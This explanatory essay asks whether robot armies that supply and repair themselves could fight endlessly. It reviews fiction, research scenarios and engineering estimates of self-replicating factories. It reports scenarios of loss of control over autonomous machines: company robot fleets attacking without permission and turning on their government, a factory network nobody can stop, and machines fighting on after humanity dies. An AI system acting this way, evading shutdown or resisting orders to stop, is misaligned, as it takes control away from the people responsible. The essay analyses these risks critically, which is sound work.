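# Self-Reproducing Robot Armies and War Without End

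## What a self-supplying army would be

A self-supplying army is a hypothetical armed force of machines that would obtain its own energy and materials, make its own parts, and repair and replace its machines without human labour or outside deliveries. Every army in history has depended on human labour for these things, which is one reason wars end. Soldiers desert, workers strike, and governments run out of money or fall. A force that needed no human labour could in principle keep fighting after its makers had lost interest in the war, lost control of the force or died. Some people call the point at which an army becomes self-supplying a military singularity.

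No self-supplying army exists, but novelists such as Stanisław Lem have imagined one, and AI researchers have recently described something close to it in their scenarios. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a set of stories in which AI leads to everyone's death. In one, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 privately owned fleets of them mine and manufacture enough to sustain the production of more robots. The fleets can also defend themselves, although people in the story dispute how well. They have most of the features of a self-supplying army, except that people are still in charge of them. The robots belong to companies, whose staff resent not being allowed to use them to defend their countries.

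### The loop behind an army

An army at war burns fuel, fires ammunition and loses vehicles to the enemy, weather and wear, and somebody has to replace them. The chain that keeps an army supplied and fighting has seven links. Energy powers all the others. Raw materials come from the ground or from scrap. Factories turn the materials into parts (motors, batteries, chips, explosives), and assembly turns the parts into working machines. Transport brings the machines to the fighting, repair keeps them in it, and command decides where they go and what they attack. Ordinary armies rely on a civilian economy for the early links. In a self-supplying army, the machines the chain produces would have to guard, supply and rebuild the mines, power plants and factories they came from, which would close the chain into a loop.

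A Ukrainian drone unit already fights with machines, but it still depends on the work of many people outside it. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a crew that launches the Zozulia, a heavy one-way attack drone with a wooden propeller and a simple petrol engine. The petrol came from an oil well through a refinery and a tanker, and people worked at every stage. The metal, electronics and explosive took even more steps to produce, involving miners, chemical workers and chip makers in many countries. This work is easy to overlook because no soldier in the unit does it.

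Farrell's crew assembled the Zozulia by hand at the launch site within minutes. Smaller drones need more preparation. ArmyInform's *Every drone has its own personality* (2026) describes a front-line workshop for FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. One soldier assembles and solders the drones, and another looks after the signal repeaters and ground equipment. A third installs the firmware, tests each drone and its components, corrects faults and adjusts the settings that keep it stable in flight. He explained that even a high-quality drone flies badly with the wrong settings.

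Units redesign their drones as well as repair them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes unit workshops where technicians change a drone's software so that it flies farther and reveals less about its position. Engineers in the same workshops adapt existing munitions for drones to carry, which is dangerous and requires the skills of a bomb disposal team. Sending a faulty batch back to the manufacturer can take days, so units prefer to keep these technicians and engineers close to the front.

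Transport has gone further towards doing without people. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) presents a system in which an operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for a group of cargo drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones fly without GPS, so jamming does not throw them off course, and the operator takes manual control only in the last minutes. The ministry credits the system with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month.

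People are still mostly in command. The Zozulia's operators can fly the aircraft over satellite internet from a control room anywhere in Ukraine. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that people still flew most of the war's drones by remote control, and that the drones did not really cooperate with one another. Software has since taken over more of the flying, but only at the end of the loop nearest the enemy, where jamming and distance give armies a reason to automate that doesn't apply to an oil refinery.

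### What an endless war would require

A war could run indefinitely only if the force fighting it made everything it needed, built machines at least as fast as it lost them, and received no effective order to stop.

In engineering, closure is the share of its requirements that a production system makes for itself. A system with full closure imports nothing, but one that comes very close can still fail. Suppose a robot-run industrial complex made its own frames, motors, batteries and explosives but bought its chips. Chips weigh so little that its closure by weight would be nearly complete, yet production would stop when the last chip was gone. Stockpiles and salvage from wrecks, including the enemy's, would only delay this. Besides weapons, the requirements include machine tools, spare parts for those tools, and whatever does the job of the soldier who notices that a drone flies badly and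 works out why.

Attrition is the loss of machines or people to enemy action and wear. Whether a force can recover from it depends on the doubling time, which is how long a stock of machines takes to build as many again. A force with a short doubling time can recover from heavy losses, but even light losses may finish one with a long doubling time. Doubling time also matters in peacetime economics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that "grows itself" and can keep growing over many doublings without being held back by a shortage of human labour. A peacetime doubling time is a best case for an army, because enemy fire hits power lines and mines as well as drones, and losing a factory early also means losing all the machines it would have built.

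An army that can replace its losses can fight forever, even if it never grows. If only one side can do this, though, the war ends with a winner. An endless war therefore needs either two such armies, neither able to defeat the other, or one such army and an opponent that keeps coming back.

The remaining way to stop such an army is to order it to stop, but that can fail too. Everyone with the authority to give the order may be dead or unwilling to give it. Jamming may block the signal, and a force designed to resist enemy hacking may reject a genuine order as a forgery. Designers would have to balance these risks against another, because the more readily a force obeys a signal to stand down, the more an enemy gains by faking one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, and that the start would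 therefore be fairly gradual. An army descended from those robots would also have human designers, at least at first, who could decide how readily it obeys such a signal and give it an expiry date.

Anyone who claims that such a war could happen therefore has to defend all three conditions, while a sceptic needs to refute only one. The war would end if the robots had a dependable off-switch, however good their factories were, or if the factories lacked a chip they needed.

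### Autonomy, speed and supply

People who discuss robot armies often conflate three questions: who chooses the target, how fast the fighting goes, and who keeps it going.

The debate on autonomous weapons is about who chooses the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) compares several official definitions, all of which rest on selecting and engaging a target without human intervention. A United Nations expert group agreed on its own characterization in a report adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. At an earlier United Nations session, he had explained that the purpose a system was designed for is irrelevant: "What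 matters is what a system is capable of doing." The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia were opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

These definitions do not cover supply. Scharre's example of existing machine control is a warship's air defence system, a kind of weapon that countries have had since at least the 1980s. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it detects incoming missiles and shoots them down with no human decision about each one. It depends on the crew and the dockyard for everything else. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry said that drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. The claim is unproven, but even if it is true, people built those drones and carried them to the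 front.

The phrase "battlefield singularity" comes from Chinese military writing and concerns the speed of combat. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that combat would speed up until the human brain could no longer cope and had to leave most decisions to machines. (Bariiev (2025), in *The Singularity Warfare*, attributes the passage to China's defence ministry, but his footnote credits Chen.) Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, brought this thinking to English-speaking readers. She found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected machines to do most of the fighting. Commanders would move from being "in the loop", where a person takes part in each decision, to being "on the loop", where a person supervises and keeps the final say. Much of the enthusiasm dated from the spring of 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion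 Lee Sedol and PLA strategists took the match as a sign of what AI could do in command. Kania did not treat these ideas as settled doctrine, and she thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely because PLA commanders like to keep control at the top.

Scharre adopted the phrase and explained the danger it describes. His Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) compares fast automated combat with automated share trading, in which algorithms have caused crashes within minutes. Exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no equivalent, so a "flash war" could escalate before anyone could intervene. *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, again uses "singularity" for the point at which people cannot keep up. Scharre told Rodriguez that he pictured swarms of thousands of drones on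 both sides of a front, with people watching like coaches on the sidelines, and that he thought this was several decades away.

In all of these accounts, people are still involved in supply. In the future that Kania reports, humans remain "planners, administrators, and commanders", and administrators make sure that fuel and ammunition arrive. Two swarms could fight too fast for any human to follow and both run out of drones by evening. Other things being equal, faster combat probably shortens a war of machines because it uses up the stock sooner. A self-supplying army could be slow. Two forces that exchanged a few shots a week and repaired the damage in between could fight for a century at a pace a human commander could follow. Speed does matter when someone tries to order the fighting to stop. Scharre asks how anyone would end a war that moves at superhuman speed, and says that "we don't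 have good answers for that".

Autonomy over targets is harder to leave out. A force might mine, build and repair without people and still wait for a human to approve each attack. Its war could last a long time, but only while humans were willing to approve attacks, which makes it a familiar sort of war. For the fighting to go on with nobody directing it, the force's weapons must also be autonomous.

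"Military singularity" has no settled definition, and similar phrases already have other uses. Bariiev's "singularity warfare" is a theory in which physical and abstract domains merge and victory goes to the side that keeps its "coherence" while breaking up the enemy's. He expects mind, human or artificial, to replace hardware as the dominant force in war, which is nearly the opposite of a theory about armies that run their own mines and factories. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University, is about weapons that think for themselves and may understand war in nonhuman terms, but such weapons could still need people to build them.

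### Evidence about a force that does not exist

Nobody has observed a self-supplying army, and nobody could run a full-scale test without building one. Even if such armies went to war, no observer could confirm that the war would never end. So the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions.

Evidence on closure comes from engineers' designs for machines that build machines and from the record of what factories and field workshops already do without people. The designs tend to be optimistic about the last few imported parts. Evidence on the balance between building and losing machines comes from economic estimates of doubling times, which assume peace, and from mathematical models of combat, whose results depend on the loss rates the modeller chooses. There are more real cases to draw on for the order to stop, though none fits exactly. Landmines stay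 dangerous long after a war, but they do not reproduce. Self-copying computer programs have escaped their authors' control, but on computers that other people power and repair. Historians and political scientists know a good deal about how wars end, but only from wars that people fought and supplied.

Written scenarios are poor evidence on any of these points, since an author can declare that the factories work. They do bear on why a government or a company would want to take people out of an army's supply in the first place.

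## Written scenarios and the reasons they give for removing people

A scenario can show how one event might lead to another and bring out a step nobody had considered, but it can't show that the events are likely. Longer stories feel more convincing, even though every added step makes the whole less probable. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story comes true about one time in four. It helps to ask which assumption each scenario depends on most and which step is least likely to follow.

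### Philip K. Dick's factories

*Second Variety* (Dick, 1953) starts with the American bloc having almost lost a war. Soviet forces have destroyed most of North America, and the bloc's governments have moved to the Moon with what remains of their industry. Small killing robots called claws rescue them. The claws come out of automatic factories deep underground, behind the Soviet lines.

Technicians on the Moon design the early claws. People keep away from the factories because they are too dangerous to approach, and in time the factories repair and redesign the claws themselves. Friendly soldiers wear a wrist tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes close, until the factories produce lead-lined models. The Soviets then ask for talks and a general on the Moon agrees to send someone, but the claws overrun the Soviet command post before the envoy arrives. In the last lines the envoy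 realises that one model carries a bomb meant for the other models, so the machines are starting a war among themselves as the human war ends.

Dick's soldiers justify the claws with a single thought: "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." The setting gives a more practical reason for leaving people out, because the factories stand on poisoned ground in enemy territory, where no workforce could live. The plot assumes that a factory could design its way around its makers' safeguard. Dick says almost nothing about where buried factories would find metal, power and electrical parts after six years of war.

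Philip K. Dick's *Autofac* (1955) describes a worldwide network of automatic factories that makes milk, clothing and razor blades for the survivors of a war. The institute that controlled the network never passed on the means of communicating with it, so nobody can tell the factories that the war is over. Each factory has its own territory, but nothing limits the network as a whole, and it has already used up half a dozen minerals. When the survivors smash one of its machines, a repair team collects the pieces and an identical machine takes its place.

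The designers did include a way to stop the network. A talking machine from the factory explains that the network will shut down once its output merely duplicates production elsewhere. But the network owns all the equipment, so there is no production elsewhere and the condition is never met. Of everything in the two stories, this kind of failure is the easiest to imagine happening.

The survivors pile up scrap tungsten where the territories of the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories overlap, knowing that both are short of it. Machines that normally ignore one another begin to fight over the heap. The factories line up allies, suspend deliveries to people and start making weapons. About thirteen months later, the network is in ruins and the settlements have fallen into near-barbarism. Two men find a sealed level still running beneath the Kansas City factory. It is shooting out pellets of microscopic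 machinery, which build miniature copies of the factory wherever they land.

Until the pellets appear, "Autofac" is an argument that a war between machines would not be endless. Self-repairing factories fight over a scarce metal, turn their remaining materials into weapons and wreck one another in little more than a year. Dick avoids this conclusion by fitting a complete industrial system into a canister that a man can pick up. The ending depends on this system having full closure, so that it can start again from whatever lies on the ground.

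### Stanisław Lem's two curves

The most complete version of the argument comes from the Polish novelist Lem (1983). His *Weapon Systems of The Twenty First Century* is written as a summary of an imaginary military history published in 2105. It is a satire on the nuclear arms race, but it gives a cause for every step in that history.

The first cause is price. An aeroplane cost about as much as a good car in the First World War and as much as thirty cars in the Second. By the end of the century, a single jet cost hundreds of millions of dollars. On that trend, each superpower would be able to afford only twenty to twenty-five new planes over the following eighty years. Meanwhile, machine control becomes very cheap because engineered bacteria grow the circuits, and a handful of circuits costs no more than a handful of corn. Armies begin to replace people when the rising price of aircraft crosses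 the falling price of machine control.

Lem then claims that fighting takes very little intelligence. He describes a wasp that paralyses a cricket, digs a burrow, checks it for damp and ants, drags the cricket in and lays an egg on it. The wasp shows skill, care and enterprise without thinking. In his history, researchers wasted decades imitating the human brain when "artificial instinct" would have been enough for 97.8 percent of jobs. Intelligence can even be a drawback in a soldier, because he wants to survive, whereas a bee will die stinging to defend its hive.

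Nuclear weapons are a third cause. Lem reasons that the more destructive a weapon is, the smaller a thing must be to survive it, and he points out that insects largely survived the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Humans cannot be made that small, so armies become swarms of insect-sized machines.

At first, people design and build the machines in these swarms. Later, other machines design them, test them in combat and send them into mass production. People therefore leave the army first and the arms industry afterwards. The highest officers keep their posts for a while, but the new armies are as complicated as an ecosystem, and no human could inspect one, let alone command it. Some of the unemployed officers join an underground revolt, which tiny police machines put down.

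Production also moves from the arms industry to the battlefield, where weapons assemble themselves from components that travel separately. Lem bases this on two problems with the weapons of his own day. Designs went out of date before industry could build them, so the speed of production came to matter more than invention. Complicated weapons also break down. He writes that a system of a million parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing, is certain to fail, though the chance is about 63 percent if the parts fail independently. Animals cope with the same problem by healing and by carrying spare organs, and the engineers in his scenario learn to copy them.

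In Lem's account, no government chooses any of this. Each one funds new weapons out of "the ever-growing fear that someone else would be first". Negotiation fails because an offer to give up one weapon suggests that the country has a better one, and because new inventions make each agreement obsolete before the diplomats have finished it. Eventually nobody can tell an attack from a natural disaster. The arms race ends at the close of the century, when the powers are desperate enough to reach a new kind of agreement. In Lem's related novel *Peace on Earth*, they agree to send all their weapons to the Moon.

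The two curves prove less than they seem to, because cheap control saves the cost of a pilot but doesn't lower the price of an engine, a battery or a tonne of explosive. Lem also needs the body of the weapon to be cheap, so he makes it tiny. In *Peace on Earth (1987)*, a 2022 review of the novel for Robohub, the roboticist Robin Murphy admires his ideas about swarms but notes that he "hand waves over limiting factors such as power and communication". A swarm needs a great deal of energy to rebuild itself, and machines the size of an ant can carry very little.

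The wasp is also a misleading model for manufacturing. It can get by on simple behaviour because its body already contains everything needed to make another wasp out of food. Robots have no such built-in means, so making another one takes mines, chip factories and people who can work out what has gone wrong. The Ukrainian technician who finds out why a drone flies badly needs more than instinct. Lem's claim therefore fits the fighting much better than the manufacturing that an endless war depends on.

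### Gray goo

Three years after Lem's text, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced the word "nanotechnology" for building things atom by atom. In it he imagined a microscopic machine in a bottle of chemicals, copying itself every thousand seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion machines. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if the chemicals lasted, but those would run out long before then. He also warned of tougher machines, able to live on almost anything, that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, quotes the warning and suggests "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment, as a more fitting name than the popular "gray goo".

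Drexler spent years trying to undo the effect. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper, summarised in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), arguing that nanotechnology did not need machines that copy themselves. Tiny tools could be fixed in place inside a desktop factory, and a tool removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Someone could still build a free-roaming replicator, but only "with great difficulty and little incentive".

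Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the grey goo scenario "an obsolete distraction". He had sketched a worst case so that readers would think about the technology's risks as well as its benefits, and he still believed that leaving out the risks would have been irresponsible. But the public came to associate the subject mainly with swarms of "nanobugs". Researchers in loosely related fields wanted to avoid that association, and some denied things that were true in response. Given another chance, he would have chosen a duller name, such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", and described the desktop factory sooner.

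Physics never ruled out gray goo, but the story included no one with a reason to build it. Readers did not notice because the picture was so vivid. A robot army is just as vivid, so it is worth checking whether anyone in the story has a reason to build one.

Phoenix and Drexler thought that weapons would be easier to build than replicators and more likely to attract investment, and they wanted people to discuss the danger as a matter of military competition and arms control. Their engineering argument against grey goo applies only partly to robot armies. An army in which every machine could copy itself would be just as wasteful, but an army could also supply itself from ordinary factories run by robots. Those factories would be large, fixed targets, however, and enemy bombing would give designers a reason to scatter production that peacetime manufacturers don't have.

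### Conditions and civil wars

Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) takes the usual objections to the idea that drone armies could threaten everyone and turns each into a condition for that threat. Small drones would have to become extremely cheap to make, and defences would have to lag behind them. General AI would have to arrive some years after the narrow AI that can steer a drone, because otherwise a far more capable AI would become the main concern first. The great powers would also have to want swarms as strategic weapons for use against whole populations.

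He drew on the nuclear arms race for that last condition. Each superpower expected to lose most of its missiles to a first strike or to enemy defences, so it built many more than it would otherwise have needed. He estimated that the Soviet arsenal was about a hundred times larger than it would have needed to be against an undefended United States. The same reasoning would produce enormous stockpiles of drones, which an accident or a hacker could then set off. He also imagined a world war for control of the whole planet, after which the winner would need machines to police all of it.

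Turchin concluded that robotic armies alone were unlikely to cause human extinction, and he put the chance at about 1 percent. That figure is a judgement rather than the result of a calculation. He thought robotic armies were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation as one element of a world war. His condition about general AI looks harder to meet now than in 2018, because AI has advanced so quickly since.

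The swarm he fears differs from an army in an endless war because it is a stockpile that somebody would use up all at once. He discusses self-supply only in passing, when he mentions robot factories that build more factories, as one reason why drones might become cheap, and swarms that include their own repair and resupply drones. He also notes that designers could give drones simple limits, such as switching off after ten hours. Somebody would have to decide to leave that limit out of an army meant to fight indefinitely.

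Two stories in Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman's *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* centre on self-supply. The paper presents them as possibilities to avoid, not as inevitable. In one, robotics companies have fleets that mine and manufacture enough to build more robots. Legislatures split along party lines over how to regulate the companies. Employees who support the government resign, leaving people who distrust it in control. When foreign spy drones approach one company's site, the company destroys them and attacks their bases without permission. Its own government sends the police, the executives answer with a secret cyberattack, and the government responds with military force. The precedent frightens companies elsewhere, and several civil wars begin at once.

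The story depends on the assumption that a government would let private fleets reach military strength before it passed a law about them. Governments have been slow to respond to new technology before, but they usually guard their monopoly on force more closely than that, and in the story authoritarian governments take over their robot industries. The fleets' ability to reproduce frightens the government and helps start the fighting, but another kind of weapon ends the war.

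The other story comes closer to a war without end. Robots take over mining, manufacturing, farming and defence, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Countries that no longer need each other's goods come to see each other as expendable. Drones replace soldiers, and AI replaces human commanders because it can coordinate tens of millions of drones at once. Leaders who want to look tough in negotiations write "red lines" into the system, so that crossing one sets off an automatic attack. Each counterattack goes slightly too far and crosses another line. Reversing the process is technically hard and looks weak to voters. As a country's people die out, "their machines are able to continue fighting".

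In this story, self-supply helps cause the war as well as prolong it, because it removes the trade that gave countries a reason to get along. Neither Dick nor Lem includes this step. The story is least convincing when leaders watch their own populations die and still refuse to switch the system off for fear of looking weak. Critch and Tsimerman don't say how long the machines keep going, which depends on factories they describe only in outline.

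### Motives, and reasons to keep people

Cost, reluctance to risk lives and fear of a rival recur in these scenarios as reasons for removing people, and all three apply more strongly to soldiers than to the people who supply them. In Lem's *Peace on Earth*, people grow less willing to face gunfire as their standard of living rises. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, governments promote battles between drones because such battles save lives and money. Neither reason applies strongly to an engineer at a chip factory a thousand kilometres from the front, who is not under fire and costs little compared with what the factory produces.

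People might leave the supply chain anyway, because companies automate mines and factories whenever robots are cheaper. A self-supplying army could then come about without anyone planning it, when an army without soldiers started buying from an industry without workers. This is the most believable path in any of the scenarios. But companies have little financial reason to automate the last few jobs. Replacing the first thousand workers at a plant saves far more than replacing the last five, who deal with unforeseen faults and could cost more to replace than they earn. Buying a rare component from abroad is also usually cheaper than building an industry to make it. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, governments go further because they put sovereignty ahead of efficiency. Without some such motive, an economy could come very close to full closure and stay there.

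Fear of a rival is a strong reason to build more weapons sooner, but a weaker reason to take the last people out of the factories. A decision to fire may have to be made within a second, while a decision to start another production run can wait hours. A government could automate the whole front line, still require a human signature before any chips reached the assembly plant, and lose very little from the delay.

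A government would benefit a lot from keeping the power to halt its robots. An enemy has no reason to make concessions for a ceasefire that the other government can't deliver, so a force that nobody can halt is useless in a negotiation. Such a force also endangers its own side, like the claws, which kill any friendly soldier who loses his tab. A government that relies on a company's robots for its supplies may find that the company has become a rival. Some rulers would see people as the greater risk, because workers strike and officers rebel, as Lem's do. But a ruler who replaces disloyal people with machines wants the machines to obey him, so he also has good reason to keep the power to stop them.

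The expectation that the enemy will kill the workers or cut them off does give a reason to remove even the last of them. It explains the buried factories in "Second Variety". Lem's nuclear strategists rely on something similar, a "dead man's revenge" in which a destroyed country strikes back automatically, and Turchin lists the doomsday weapon among the things an arms race might produce. A government that feared a crushing first blow might want factories that could carry on without it, and would want its enemies to know about them. It would then have to make sure that someone could still order the factories to stop after the blow, perhaps by giving the codes to several people in different countries, unlike the institute in "Autofac", which kept them to itself.

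## Engineering and economic estimates of machines that build machines

A government that wanted its factories to keep running without it would need machines that could make more machines and every part and tool involved. Mathematicians showed long ago that this is possible in principle. How complete such a system would have to be and how fast it could grow are much less certain.

### Von Neumann's scheme

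*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports two objections to the idea that a machine can reproduce itself. The first, an old one, is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it has to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The second, simpler objection is that machines can only make things less complicated than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars that could not build an assembly line, however many there were.

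The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the late 1940s. His machine has three working parts and a tape that describes them. A constructor builds any machine whose description it reads. A copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs the other two in the right order. Reproduction takes four steps:

1. The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
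2. The controller feeds the same tape to the copier, which makes a second tape.
3. The controller puts the second tape into the new machine.
4. The controller switches the new machine on.

The design avoids an endless regress because the tape only has to describe the three working parts. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, much as a photocopier can duplicate a page in any language. Living cells likewise use DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it when they divide.

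If D stands for the working parts and φ(D) for the tape describing them, then D with φ(D) produces another D with φ(D). Von Neumann saw that the tape could describe something extra, F. A machine with the tape φ(D + F) makes an F every time it copies itself. F can be anything the constructor can build, and in a self-supplying army it would be a weapon.

Von Neumann pictured a self-reproducing machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one its tape calls for, and throws it back if not. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that these parts are free and already fairly advanced. If the parts are advanced enough, reproduction becomes trivial. A robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Von Neumann later proved rigorously that self-reproduction is logically possible, but his proof was for patterns on a grid of squares, each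 in one of 29 states. These patterns need no mining or smelting, so the proof leaves open where a real machine would get its parts.

### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara in California for about ten weeks, and one team designed a factory that would build copies of itself out of lunar soil. A spacecraft would land a "seed" weighing 100 tons. Five paving robots would melt soil into slabs for the floor, and mining robots would dig a circular pit around it. Inside, one department would separate the soil into useful elements, another would turn these into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. After a year of setting up, the factory would be 120 metres across and would make 100 tons of its own components every year.

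The team assumed the 100 tons and the one year before making its estimates. Freitas and Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that 100 tons was a weight NASA could expect to land on the Moon, and that engineers could not simply have scaled many of the subsystems down further. A former NASA administrator had also used the figure in public. The team chose one year for similar reasons, then estimated whether equipment of roughly that weight could make its own weight in that time. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who presented the design at a conference, described its numbers as "only crude estimates" and the design as a proof of principle.

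They also write that the factory's output could reach about a million tons a year after ten years. This assumes that all the factories work together on each new one, so that a hundred of them finish the next in about a hundredth of a year. The number of factories then multiplies by about 2.7 each year. If it only doubled each year, a factory that spent its first year setting up would have become 512 factories after ten years, with an output of 51,200 tons a year, about a twentieth as much. Real building work doesn't speed up the way the higher figure assumes, because concrete has to set and some jobs have to wait for others.

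The team's more lasting contribution was to treat closure as something an engineer could calculate. They divided it into matter, energy and information, since a factory that makes all its own parts still fails if it has no power or nothing to direct it. They also asked whether the factory could make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. For example, a factory that wears out ball bearings faster than it makes them does not have full closure.

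Earlier studies had estimated that space factories that did not reproduce could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. According to Freitas and Merkle, the 1980 team aimed for 100 percent closure of materials, parts and energy. It did not require full closure of information, and accepted that people on Earth might run the factory by remote control. The team did not demonstrate closure of parts, which would have required a list of every screw, spring and washer in the factory and a way to make each one.

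### The last few percent

For materials, Freitas and Zachary did work out a figure. They asked how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of each element for one kilogram of machine. For any one element, the answer is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which they set at 93 percent. Lunar soil is about 13 percent iron, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. But the soil has only about 14 parts per million of copper. If the machine is just 1 percent copper, it needs about 750 kilograms.

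A factory made of the same 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. The team reduced this to 45 kilograms by designing its factory around 18 elements. In both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil was enough for more than 90 percent closure, so the last tenth of the material took more digging than all the rest. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth.

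Engineers have continued to simplify their designs. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) describes a machine designed around the materials available on the Moon, with 3D-printed major components. An army has less freedom to simplify its machines because they have to beat the enemy's. Ores on Earth are much richer than lunar soil, which helps, but the richest deposits of different metals are often on different continents.

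It is harder for a factory to make all of its own parts than all of its own materials. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that a factory with full closure must make all of its own components and the tools that make them. Filling a gap means adding a machine, and the new machine has parts of its own, some of which the factory may not be able to make. According to Freitas and Zachary, if making each part adds one or more new parts on average, the list of parts the factory must make grows forever. If it adds fewer than one, the list stops growing but can still become very long. An average of 0.5 doubles the original list, 0.9 makes it ten times as long, and 0.99 makes it a hundred times as long. They wrote that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

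Freitas and Merkle use the term "vitamin parts" for things that a factory needs in small amounts but can't easily make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts weigh very little, but the equipment that makes them is enormous. They estimate that a chip-making machine might weigh 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. A factory that imported a few ounces of chips would need several tons less machinery, which is why chips come first on most lists of things to import.

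Bearings and precision tools pose a different problem, because errors can build up over generations. A slightly worn machine tool makes slightly inaccurate parts, and the next machine tool may be less accurate if it is built from them. Skilled machinists can make a tool more accurate than the one they started with, but this takes careful measurement and a lot of judgement.

The NASA team set aside 7 of the seed's 100 tons for making chips, which made more sense in 1980 than it does now. One machine for printing today's most advanced chips weighs more than the entire seed. But a simple drone can fly on much older kinds of chips, which are easier to make. Running a mine or finding a fault in a furnace without human help probably takes more computing power, so the factories might need better chips than the weapons do.

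Full closure is still possible in the sense that a whole economy can reproduce its factories. Freitas and Merkle argue that the factories of the United States prove this, since together they can make more factories. They also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which turned ore, coal and rubber into finished cars, but it didn't make copies of itself and its rubber came from Brazil. Freitas and Merkle count an economy as self-replicating even if people direct it, so their American example doesn't show that machines can replicate without people. For that they rely on computer viruses, which copy themselves without human guidance. But a virus only has to copy a file, and it runs on a computer that somebody else built.

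AI could fill part of this gap. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a 2024 proposal by the engineer Carl Feynman, starts from the old observation that a machine shop can make any of its own parts, given steel, time and a machinist. Feynman argues that electronics can now do the machinist's job. His design, which he calls an Autofac, the name of Dick's factories, would still need inputs, though he wants to make them as few and as simple as possible. Reducing the inputs may be enough for a profitable business, but an army cut off from its suppliers would still need a source of steel.

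### Two quick estimates of doubling time

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast such machines could multiply. Davidson and Hadshar call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. They assume that physical technology stays as it is, but that cheap AI is plentiful and can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

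They begin by comparing what factories produce in a year with the value of the buildings and machines that produce it. A factory worth $1 billion that made $1 billion of new equipment a year could replace itself in a year. For American manufacturing as a whole, they cite the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, whose data for 2022 show $2.6 trillion of value produced with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which would make American manufacturing smaller than many single companies, so it must mean trillions. The ratio is the same either way.) Dividing capital by output gives

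5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The note's summary table inverts this fraction, but the calculation in the text does not. If new equipment were immediately used to make more equipment, growth would compound and the stock would double in about 17 months, ignoring wear.

They then adjust the two-year estimate. New factories often take more than a year to build, and human labour makes up roughly half the cost of equipment. But robots could work day and night, and AI management might make the same equipment two to four times as productive. This last adjustment is the most speculative, and it brings their estimate to "1 year or less". They don't correct for the fact that manufacturing value added excludes the ore and electricity manufacturers buy, even though mines and power stations need capital too.

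Forethought's other estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and was twice as productive in each, would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years,

or five months. The catch is that the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads the cost of the factory over perhaps ten years. An economy doubling every year would have to pay for its new factories about ten times as fast. Davidson and Hadshar argue that a doubling time of two years leaves enough room for this, since factories would cost five times as much per robot and the robot would earn six times as much as in five months. In fact, two years is only 4.8 times as long as five months, so on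 their figures the robot would roughly break even. They settle on one to two years, then bring it down to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

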